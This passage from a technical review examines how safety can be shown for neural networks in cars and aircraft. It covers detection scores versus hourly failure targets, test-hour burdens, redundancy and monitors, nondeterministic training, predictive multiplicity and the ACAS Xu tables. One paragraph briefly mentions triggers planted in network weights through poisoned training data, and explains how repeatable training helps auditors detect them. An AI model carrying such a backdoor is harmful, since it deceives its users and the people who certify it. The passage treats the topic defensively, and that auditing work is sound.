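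Daw and Holloway report that, in a later phase of the battery work, limitations in the data prevented a full demonstration of intent and correctness for the battery-health network, but the study still established innocuity. That conclusion can't follow from the 2023 argument, because correctness is one of its steps. It would make sense if the system around the network could tolerate any estimate of the battery's health and failure there had only minor consequences.

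The Overarching Properties therefore move the difficulty from the network to the safety assessment and the equipment around it. This helps when that equipment has independent information, such as a second instrument that can reveal a wrong estimate. An automatic braking system that depends on its camera network to tell a pedestrian from a shadow has no such check. If the network misses someone, the downstream software receives the same output as for an empty road.

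## Why good accuracy scores do not show that a safety requirement is met

Developers usually report how often a network misses people as a score on labelled test images, whereas a safety requirement is typically stated in dangerous events per hour of driving or flight. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) puts the rate of severe accidents for human drivers at about one in 10⁵ hours. It suggests that automated cars should do 10 to 100 times better, which allows one collision in 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours. Whether a detector that finds pedestrians in 99.9% of frames meets that target depends on which pedestrians it misses, how long each miss lasts and what the rest of the car does in the meantime.

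### What the scores count

A detected box normally counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled box by at least 50% or 70% of the area the two cover together. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give the standard definitions:

- accuracy = correct answers / all answers;
- precision = correct detections / all detections;
- recall = correct detections / all objects that are really there.

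If the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and a detector draws 950 boxes, 900 of them correct, its precision is 94.7% and its recall is 90%. Accuracy applies to yes-or-no answers and can mislead when one answer is rare. If 1% of images contain a pedestrian, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero.

Detectors also attach a confidence to each box. Lowering the confidence needed to report a box lets the detector find more objects but usually adds false detections. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over all object classes. The finished product runs at one point on that curve, so two detectors with the same mAP can differ in precision or recall at the setting the car uses.

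Accuracy scores normally give every object the same weight. In one of Gamerdinger and colleagues' simulated scenes, a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses a vehicle that is about to hit the car from the left. Over 28 frames, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other vehicles. A safety score that weights each object by how soon it could collide and how badly people would be hurt falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The two scores agreed in most scenes. The detector was a statistical model whose errors the researchers could control, so this scene shows that the scores can diverge but not how often they would with a real network.

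How long a perception system misses an object can matter more than how often it does. In the simulated car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead more often prevented collisions until the detection rate reached about 75%, but made no difference above that. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports collisions in 27.3% of simulated highway runs in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

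Many errors have no effect on the car at all. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision, by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. A phantom car in the next lane may do neither. Even a relevant error needs a dangerous situation before it can cause a collision, so they estimate

collision rate = (rate of relevant errors) × (probability of a situation in which such an error causes a collision),

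and add the results for errors that understate the danger and errors that overstate it. Using recordings from German highways, they calculated that a car needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to go 10⁶ hours between collisions.

The multiplication is valid only if errors and dangerous situations are independent. A queue of stopped cars in heavy rain is harder to detect and more dangerous to miss, so the true collision rate could be higher than the formula gives.

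### From frames to hours

*The missing link* (2021) describes the gap between measuring a detector's accuracy and measuring safety. A hazard comes from a sequence of errors, while the detector works on one frame at a time, so a safety argument needs a formula that connects single-frame errors to hazards.

A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. If there is always a pedestrian in view and the detector misses them in 0.1% of frames, it makes 108 misses an hour. Suppose the car is in danger only after ten misses in a row, which last a third of a second. If misses are independent, the probability of a miss in every frame of a particular run of ten is 0.001¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. If the detector always misses in all ten frames or in none, the probability is 10⁻³, the same as for one frame.

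A simple model for the cases in between adds one number, the probability that a miss continues into the next frame. Each row of this table describes a detector that misses 108 frames an hour:

| Chance that a miss continues | Average length | Separate misses per hour | Misses of ten frames or more per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent frames) | 1 frame | 108 | 10⁻²⁵ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 54 | 0.1 |
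| 90% | 10 frames | 11 | 4 |
| 99% | 100 frames | 1 | 1 |

All four detectors have a recall of 99.9%, and a test on unrelated photographs could not tell them apart.

A detector that misses an object in one frame tends to miss it in the next, because the cause of the miss tends to persist. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) found that the chance of detecting a pedestrian in street video depends on how much of the person is visible and on other people nearby, and neither changes much in a thirtieth of a second. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at neighbouring moments as highly correlated, and gives the example of a distant car that a lidar detector lost for three time steps and then found again. If a tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame, treats misses as independent with a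 5% chance each, its estimated probability that the car exists falls from 0.999 to 0.11 after those three misses. If it allows for misses that persist, the estimate is still 0.875.

Motro and Ghosh also measured how much a tracker's score improves when it allows for persistent errors, using three kinds of detector. The score starts at 100 and falls with every miss, false detection and confused identity. Allowing for persistent false detections raised it by 5 to 14 points, which is strong evidence that false detections come in runs. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2 to 1.3 points, perhaps because the tracker already accounted for cars hidden behind other objects. A developer can't derive a value for the first column of the table from these gains, and would have to measure it on continuous recordings, separately for conditions such as rain and darkness.

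### How much testing a failure rate takes

Test driving avoids the conversion because it counts dangerous events per hour directly. The difficulty is the number of hours. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

A developer who sees no failures in 3/*p* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p*. For rates per hour, the burden is:

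| Highest acceptable rate per hour | Hours without a failure | One vehicle or test rig | 1,000 running together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A car maker with a large fleet could complete the testing in the second row and perhaps the third, although a single failure raises the amount required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. The test conditions also have to match those of real use. The last row is the aviation target for catastrophic failures, and no test programme can complete the testing it requires.

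Counting frames makes a safety requirement look easier to verify than it is. At 30 frames per second, three million frames without a miss take only 28 hours to record. If the frames were independent, they would support a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per frame, which still allows about one miss every nine hours. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the real evidence is weaker. A limit of 10⁻⁹ misses per hour corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁴ per frame, while a detector with 99.9% recall has a miss rate of 10⁻³, eleven orders of magnitude higher.

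Two papers from 1993 set out these limits for software in general. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They also considered testing a program, fixing each bug and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For six programs with published failure data, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

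Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an engineer is entitled to believe after a test without failures. Starting from no prior knowledge, the probability of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand. Other evidence can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence then has to come from the other evidence, not the testing. To justify claiming a median life of 10⁶ hours after 10³ hours of testing, an engineer must essentially have believed that figure before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good development process could justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all of its first ten products, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11-in-12 chance of succeeding on the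 next.

They also point out that a bug fix may introduce a new fault, so the repaired program has to run for a long time again before anyone can be confident in it. The same applies to a retrained network.

The committee that wrote DO-178A, the 1985 edition of the aviation standard, had reached a similar conclusion. According to a passage quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, it examined techniques for estimating the probability of software errors after verification and found none whose results it could trust sufficiently, so the standard set no numerical limits for such errors. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that it also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

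The planned aviation standard for machine learning relies on measured performance. Slides on a draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The draft applies only up to Level C, where the usual limit is about 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour. Showing statistically that a system meets that limit is demanding but achievable. At Level A, measured performance could not replace the evidence that requirements and code provide for conventional software.

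### Scores designed for safety

Some researchers have tried to add the missing information to the score. A planner-centred score measures how much the car's planned behaviour changes when the planner is given the detected objects instead of the true ones. Missing a parked car far behind then has no effect on the score. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) reports that people agreed with such a score significantly more often than with existing detection scores. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) argues against this approach because the result depends on which planner the tester uses, and the tester has to study the planner's failures to understand the result.

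*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tests how well these scores predict collisions in a driving simulator. The same simulated car drove 36 routes with each of 16 lidar detectors. The correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90 for average precision, but only 0.77 and 0.65 for two planner-centred scores. Giving nearby objects more weight in the average precision raised its correlation to 0.955.

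That result supports the ordinary score over planner-centred scores, but all the tests used one planner. Half the detectors were also copies saved midway through training, and it is easier to rank detectors of very different quality than to choose between good ones.

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) score detectors using geometry instead of a planner. Their score measures whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. A box that is too close may cause early braking, while one that is too far away may cause a crash. In their earlier simulations, mAP correlated at 0.70 with the collision rate. The nuScenes Detection Score, which also accounts for errors in position, size, direction and speed, reached 0.81, and averaging it with their own measure gave 0.93. Two well-known detectors, PGD and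 BEVFusion, did well on the standard scores but less well on the new one.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Liao and colleagues compared systems that use only a car's own sensors with systems that also receive data from sensors at the roadside. The last column uses a measure that penalises boxes placed too far from the car:

| System | Ordinary mAP, from the car's viewpoint | mAP with the distance penalty |
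|---|---|---|
| Lidar on the car | 57.0% | 55.1% |
| Camera and lidar on the car | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Lidar on the car and at the roadside | 67.5% | 55.8% |

The roadside lidar helped the system find more objects but tended to shift the boxes slightly away from the car. A developer choosing by ordinary mAP would pick the third system, while one who cared about distance would pick the second.

Training a network to make the safer kind of error can lower its standard score while making driving safer. Liao and colleagues trained SparseDrive, a network that both perceives the road and plans a path, with an added penalty for boxes that fail to cover the near side of an object. Across ten training runs, the penalty lowered the average nuScenes score from 52.4% to 51.5%, but it also lowered the collision rate of the planned paths from 0.111% to 0.078%.

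These results justify using a safety score to choose between detectors, because a correlation of 0.93 means that detectors with better scores tend to have fewer collisions. But a developer still can't tell from a score whether the failure rate is one collision in a thousand hours or one in a million.

### Whether redundancy can close the gap

Many engineers would reply that nobody expects a network to meet the requirement alone. Several networks can check each other, a tracker can bridge short gaps, and a monitor can reject doubtful outputs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, outlines a safety assessment in which monitoring and filtering complement the network's performance guarantees.

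Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that each fail once in a million runs, with a majority vote deciding the output. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, the system's probability of failing in an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. Without assuming independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

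Suppose a car uses three networks to detect pedestrians and reacts whenever any of them reports one, correctly or not. Each network misses pedestrians in 0.1% of frames. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same frame with probability 10⁻⁹, or about once in 9,000 hours at 30 frames per second. Now suppose that 1% of frames are hard, and that each network independently misses 10% of those and none of the others. Each still misses 0.1% of frames overall, but the probability that all three miss the same frame is now 0.01 × 0.1³ = 10⁻⁵, or about once an hour.

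In this example the networks' errors on any one hard frame are independent, and the joint failures come entirely from the variation in difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason why even separately developed programs fail together. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

The best-known measurement of whether different versions of a program fail independently comes from hand-written programs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs with an average failure rate of 0.0007. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software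 design diversity* that using different versions is more reliable than using a single one, though researchers disagree about how much more.

Gaps in training data can also cause neural networks to share errors, as happened with the three detectors trained on KITTI's incomplete labels. That result doesn't measure how often networks miss the same pedestrian on the road. Different training data and sensors should reduce shared errors, but fog can degrade a camera and a lidar at once.

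A developer can't show with a short test that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10⁴ hours and fail together once in 10⁵ hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. To support the claim, the engineer has to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

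Monitors have a similar limit. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of its errors, and that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor. More elaborate monitors are not yet accurate enough either. *TRIM* (2026) tested monitors that track a 3D detector's internal activity over several frames. The best one had a false alarm rate of 64% when set to catch 90% of errors, and 76% when set to catch 95%. Reducing undetected errors a hundredfold would require catching 99% of errors, but every version then had a false alarm rate of at least 92%, so a car that reacted to each alarm could hardly drive.

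Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a program's surroundings so that it does not need ultra-high reliability. They cite British nuclear guidance, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a car's target is 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour and a separate emergency brake fails once in 10,000 demands, the network can create one dangerous situation every 1,000 hours and the car will still meet the target. By the rule of 3/*p*, showing this takes 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerous error from the network and 30,000 successful demands on the brake, both of which are feasible. But the 30,000 demands have to come from the kinds of situation in which the network fails, because a brake that works in 9,999 out of 10,000 ordinary emergencies may do much worse in the heavy rain that hid the pedestrian from the camera.

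## Training twice gives two different networks

A road test is evidence about one particular set of weights. If the developer trains the network again, the result is a different network, even when the data and the training program are the same. Engineers often say that this is because neural networks are "nondeterministic", but the word covers three separate questions:

- Does a frozen network always give the same output for the same input?
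- Does the same training procedure always produce the same weights?
- Do networks that pass the same tests behave alike on other inputs?

Engineers can make outputs and weights repeat exactly, though this slows computation somewhat. Even then, two networks with equal test scores can behave differently.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Single-precision arithmetic, a common format for a network's numbers, keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives a result that rounds back to 10⁸. Therefore

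(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

A neuron adds up many products, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits such sums among threads that run in parallel. If the program adds the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, the last digits of the total can change from run to run. For the horn, this would matter only when the network's output is extremely close to the threshold of 0.6.

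Small differences matter more in a language model, because each word it produces affects the next. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running a frozen model, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. The server processes requests in batches and uses the batch size to choose among kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation. Two kernels can round the same sum differently.

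*CoRun* (2026) distinguishes position invariance from batch invariance. Position invariance means that a request gets the same output in any slot of a batch of fixed shape. Batch invariance is stronger because the output must also stay the same when the batch size or the other requests change. An aircraft computer that runs one camera image at a time through a fixed program doesn't need batch invariance. This is why The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, can write in its glossary that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic.

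Output that is repeatable on one computer may differ on another. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), Intel's mathematics library gives identical results only while the program, the processor's instruction set and the number of threads stay fixed. One of the nine configurations used by Valot and colleagues didn't match their trained helicopter model. Aviation already addresses this problem by testing on the final hardware and keeping it fixed. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires an impact analysis for any change to the platform that runs the network.

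Batch invariance now slows shared servers much less than it used to. In January 2026, *LLM-42* reported that a batch-invariant kernel for multiplying matrices ran 63% slower than the standard one, and that a single request for deterministic output cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. By November, Xin and colleagues had reduced the delay per word-piece to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into the two serving programs they tested.

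### Why the weights differ

The order of the training examples is enough to change a network. Suppose the six-weight network starts from its original weights and trains for one step on each of two examples, both labelled "warn": 500 feet at 1,500 feet per minute, and 800 feet at 1,200 feet per minute. The first neuron's output weight ends at 0.638 if the 500-foot example comes first and at 0.628 if it comes second. The other five weights also differ slightly.

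Both networks sound the horn for both examples. But in level flight at 350 feet, the output is 0.595 if the 500-foot example came first and 0.605 if it came second. The threshold is 0.6, so only one network sounds the horn.

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, divide the causes of variation into two groups. Some randomness is deliberate because it improves training:

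- random starting weights;
- a random order of examples;
- random alterations to the training images;
- layers that switch off random neurons at each step.

A pseudo-random number generator controls all of these, and fixing its starting value, or seed, makes them repeat. The rest of the variation comes from the software and hardware. Programs that load data in parallel can deliver it in a different order each time. Some libraries time several kernels at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which can differ between runs. Parallel threads also add numbers in varying orders.

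Pham and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times with every seed fixed, on identical hardware and software. Its overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, and its accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The camel percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so a small sample may explain part of the spread. Of 901 researchers and practitioners who answered their survey, 83.8% were unaware of or unsure about such variation with fixed seeds.

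*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often two trained ResNet-50 networks disagree on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pairs of networks gave different answers on 14.89% of the test images when only the deliberate randomness varied, and on 14.68% when only the hardware and software varied. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points or less. Varying both together produced little or no extra disagreement.

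*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared pairs of short training runs that were identical except for a slight change to one starting weight. The resulting networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions. This helps explain why the source of the variation matters so little. Training amplifies small differences, so a rounding error can make two runs diverge just as a new seed can.

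Deterministic hardware solves only part of the problem. Google's TPU chips repeat a training run exactly if the seeds and the data order are fixed. Zhuang and colleagues then put all 50,000 training images into a single batch and changed only their order. Mathematically, every order gives the same sum and therefore the same network, but the networks' predictions still differed because the order changed the rounding.

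### The price of exact repetition

To make training repeat exactly, an engineer has to fix the random seeds, the data order, the kernels and the order of every sum. Zhuang and colleagues found that this multiplied GPU time by 1.01 to 2.11 for ten common networks, and by 7.46 in the worst case, a test network with large filters on an older GPU.

More recent methods differ in how much they keep identical. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) replaced one nondeterministic operation with custom code and obtained identical weights in separate runs on the same hardware.

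*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making sums exact, so that their order no longer matters. It relies on four-bit numbers, whose products usually fit into the 24 binary digits of a single-precision total without rounding. The program checks each sum and recalculates it exactly if the check can't rule out rounding. In runs of 200 training steps, a language model's weights stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA processors. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a complete training run that outsiders can repeat and check bit by bit.

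| Method | What repeats exactly | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Custom operation in the medical networks | Weights, on the same hardware | About 1.01 |
| PyTorch's deterministic mode, as reported in the medical study | Weights, on one release and platform | 1.2–1.3 |
| CertiSum, larger inputs | Weights, across two makers' processors | 1.12–1.61 |
| OPEN-1B, on six machines | Weights, with records for an audit | About 5 |

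The baselines differ, so the figures show only roughly how much determinism slows training. DeepSeek's V4 model shows that even frontier-scale training can be deterministic from end to end. For an avionics network with some 13,000 weights, training at a fifth of the normal speed would matter little. It is harder to say how much a repeatable training run helps with certification.

### Regenerating and correcting a network

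DO-178C requires developers to archive a project's data so that someone can later duplicate, regenerate, retest or modify the software. For the horn, the archive would contain the requirements, source code, tests, compiler and build instructions. An engineer could recompile the program years later, or change the 500 to 600 and rebuild it.

A developer who stores a network's weights can copy them to a new aircraft, rerun the old tests, and recompile the inference code with the same file. But the stored weights aren't enough to repeat the training, which requires the starting weights, a deterministic process, and the records of data and code versions that Gariel and colleagues propose. They also cite advice from EASA and Daedalean that learning should be repeatable.

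Repeatable training helps against planted triggers, which tests alone can't rule out. If training is exactly repeatable, an auditor can rerun it and check that the declared data and code produce the delivered weights. The auditor still has to inspect the data, since rerunning the training on poisoned images would reproduce the trigger.

Deterministic training guarantees the same network from the same data, but it helps much less with modifications. Suppose an engineer finds 40 foggy runway images with wrong labels, corrects them and trains again with the same seed on a fully deterministic system. The new run matches the old one until it reaches the first corrected label. The two can then diverge, as the runs did after the change to a single starting weight, so even a small correction to the data may not produce a similar network.

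The engineer also needs more than one run to tell whether the correction helped. Pham and colleagues make this point about a published method that improved a classifier's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The same classifier's accuracy could vary by 2.9 points between identical runs. A fair comparison would need several runs with the old labels and several with the new ones.

Another option is to start from the delivered weights and continue training on the corrected images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found that changes made late in training caused less disagreement than early ones, so this should change fewer of the old answers. Continued training still changes weights that many inputs share, so the developer has to repeat the old tests.

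EASA's 2024 guidance, the *Concept Paper*, applies this reasoning to certified models. If a developer updates a model using a newer version of the training framework, 15 objectives on learning apply again, even though the data and requirements have not changed. The same 15 apply in full when a developer trains an existing model further for a new task. If a developer moves a model to a different aircraft computer without retraining it, EASA expects no change to those 15, and the developer has to repeat only the implementation and integration work.

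### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training set that were not used in training. The two horn networks are a small example, since both pass the tests at 500 and 800 feet but differ in level flight at 350 feet.

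D'Amour and colleagues measured how much such networks differ by training ResNet-50 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also ran the final stage of training 30 separate times on BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. They tested all the resulting networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures and then on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't. Some stress tests used heavily altered versions of the same pictures. Another, ObjectNet, used pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

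| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary pictures and about 11 points on pixelated ones. A developer could not have used the scores on ordinary pictures to find the networks that did better on altered ones, because the two sets of scores showed no clear correlation.

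Individual answers varied more than average accuracy. Two ResNets disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures, and two BiT networks disagreed on 6% and 25%. Some of these disagreements are harmless because both networks were wrong, in different ways. BiT, the larger network, was more consistent, but its accuracy after a change of contrast still varied about twenty times as much between training runs as its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

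An aircraft maker could fairly object to the pixelation result, since no sensible operational design domain includes pictures so damaged that a network recognises only a fifth of them. The objection applies less to another of D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, on a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They repeated its final training ten times and tested the resulting networks on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set, and by more than the smaller number of images would explain. A clinic could easily buy such a camera, just as a car maker could change its camera supplier.

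The results for a network that identifies skin conditions were weaker. D'Amour and colleagues checked four skin types, and only one showed more variation between networks than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). With four tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in nine.

Networks also differ on the kind of data they were trained on. Zhuang and colleagues trained classifiers on celebrity photographs in which few of the men or older people belonged to the class the network had to find. The rate at which networks missed that class varied from network to network, by up to 4.6 times as much for men as for the whole dataset. A requirement on overall accuracy would not have revealed this variation. Two pedestrian detectors with equal recall could differ widely in how often they miss children.

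### Counting the answers that depend on the choice of network

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure the problem from the point of view of the person affected. Predictive multiplicity means that models with almost equal accuracy give conflicting answers. They start with a baseline model *h₀*, usually the most accurate one, and consider every competing model whose error rate is at most ε higher. They then define two measures:

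- **Ambiguity** is the share of examples for which at least one competing model gives a different answer from *h₀*.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of answers that would change if the developer replaced *h₀* with a single competing model.

In their illustration, 100 examples fall into four groups of 25, and each of four classifiers gets a different group wrong, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two classifiers disagree on the two groups they get wrong, so discrepancy is 50%. On every example, one of the four disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

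Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for simple linear models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the competing models the developer chose.

These figures are exact because an optimisation program can search all the competing linear models, but nobody can search all the competing versions of a network with millions of weights. Training 50 copies samples only a few of them, so the disagreement among those copies may understate the true figure. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that both measures also changed considerably with the performance score used to define the competing models.

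High accuracy limits the problem on familiar inputs. When two networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of *h₀*) + ε.

If a pedestrian detector is wrong on 0.01% of test images, another with the same error rate can disagree with it on at most 0.02% of them. This limit applies only to the images on which the developer measured the error rates. Two detectors that agree almost perfectly on the test set can still disagree about every image from a new camera.

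Two conventional programs can also pass the same tests and behave differently on other inputs, but reviewers check their code as well. Verifying a network relies mostly on tests, and passing them shows only that the delivered network is one of many that would have passed.

### Narrowing the choice

D'Amour and colleagues recommend turning each behaviour that matters into an explicit requirement and writing a stress test for it. If the detector has to work with a new camera, for example, the developer should test it with that camera. The developer can also train many networks and keep the one that does best on the stress test, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Part of that network's lead over the others will be luck, so it needs another test on fresh images.

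This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. D'Amour and colleagues found little correlation between networks' scores on different kinds of altered images, so each condition needs its own test. For example, choosing the network that scores best on pixelated images wouldn't reliably give one that scores well on blurred images.

Developers can also combine several networks into an ensemble and average their outputs. If the effects of the seeds are independent, averaging ten networks cuts the variation due to the seed to about a third. Disagreement among the networks is also a useful warning, and D'Amour and colleagues note that ensembles have proved effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs. But the aircraft or car has to run ten networks instead of one, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all ten learned from the same data.

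A regulator may see no need for any of this, because passengers will fly with only one of the networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA separates training from the frozen model and prefers that developers rely as little as possible on the training environment. The FAA also wants evidence about the deployed model, and has criticised the draft of ED-324 for focusing on the development process.

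A developer can address the worry that training doesn't repeat by freezing the weights, storing them and testing that exact file on the final hardware. It then doesn't matter whether another run would have produced different weights. But nobody can test the file on every input, and on untested inputs the developer is relying on behavior that depends partly on the random seed.

It also means that the evidence no longer applies once the weights change. In the earlier example of a car with a separate emergency brake, retraining the network means starting the 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerous error again from zero. Retraining may also undermine the evidence for the brake, even though the brake is unchanged, because the new network may fail in situations that the brake tests didn't include.

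## When the network copies a known function: the ACAS Xu collision avoidance tables

The evidence is much stronger when a network copies a function that already exists in another form. Researchers trained the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, to reproduce a table of turn advice, so a tester can look up the right answer for any test.

### A table of 449 million situations

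The designers of ACAS Xu did not write rules for when to turn. They modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each piece of advice leads to various next situations with known probabilities. Collisions have a high cost in this model, and unnecessary alerts a lower one. Long before any flight, a computer calculates the expected cost of each piece of advice *a* in each situation *s*:

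cost(s, a) = immediate cost of *a* in *s* + average, over the possible next situations s′, of the lowest cost available in s′.

In flight, the drone looks up its situation and follows the advice with the lowest cost. The five options are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice.

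*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) examines tables with 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 headings, 12 values for each speed and 10 time values. This gives 89.8 million situations for each of the five kinds of previous advice, or 449 million in all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that an earlier table took up more than 2 gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) says that even that table is a heavily reduced version, and that a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

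Forty-five networks replace the table, one for each combination of nine time values and five kinds of previous advice. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

With a rule for situations between its entries, the table is a complete specification. It is also a test oracle, and a computer making a million comparisons per second could check the network against all 449 million entries in seven and a half minutes. Christensen and colleagues use the same data for training and testing. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it is reasonable here because the data contain every case on the grid, so the network has no others to generalise to.

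A network can give different advice from the table it was trained to copy. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their tables. Where the table advises "clear of conflict", the networks matched it in 92% to 99% of situations. Where the table calls for a turn, they matched it in only 57% to 70%. An overall score would hide this gap. If 95% of situations needed no turn, the network that scored worst on turns would still agree with the table 95.7% of the time. The comparison may somewhat understate how well the networks copy their tables, because they may have been trained on a different version. The tables used in the comparison have ten values for time, and the networks have only nine.

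### Proving properties with Reluplex

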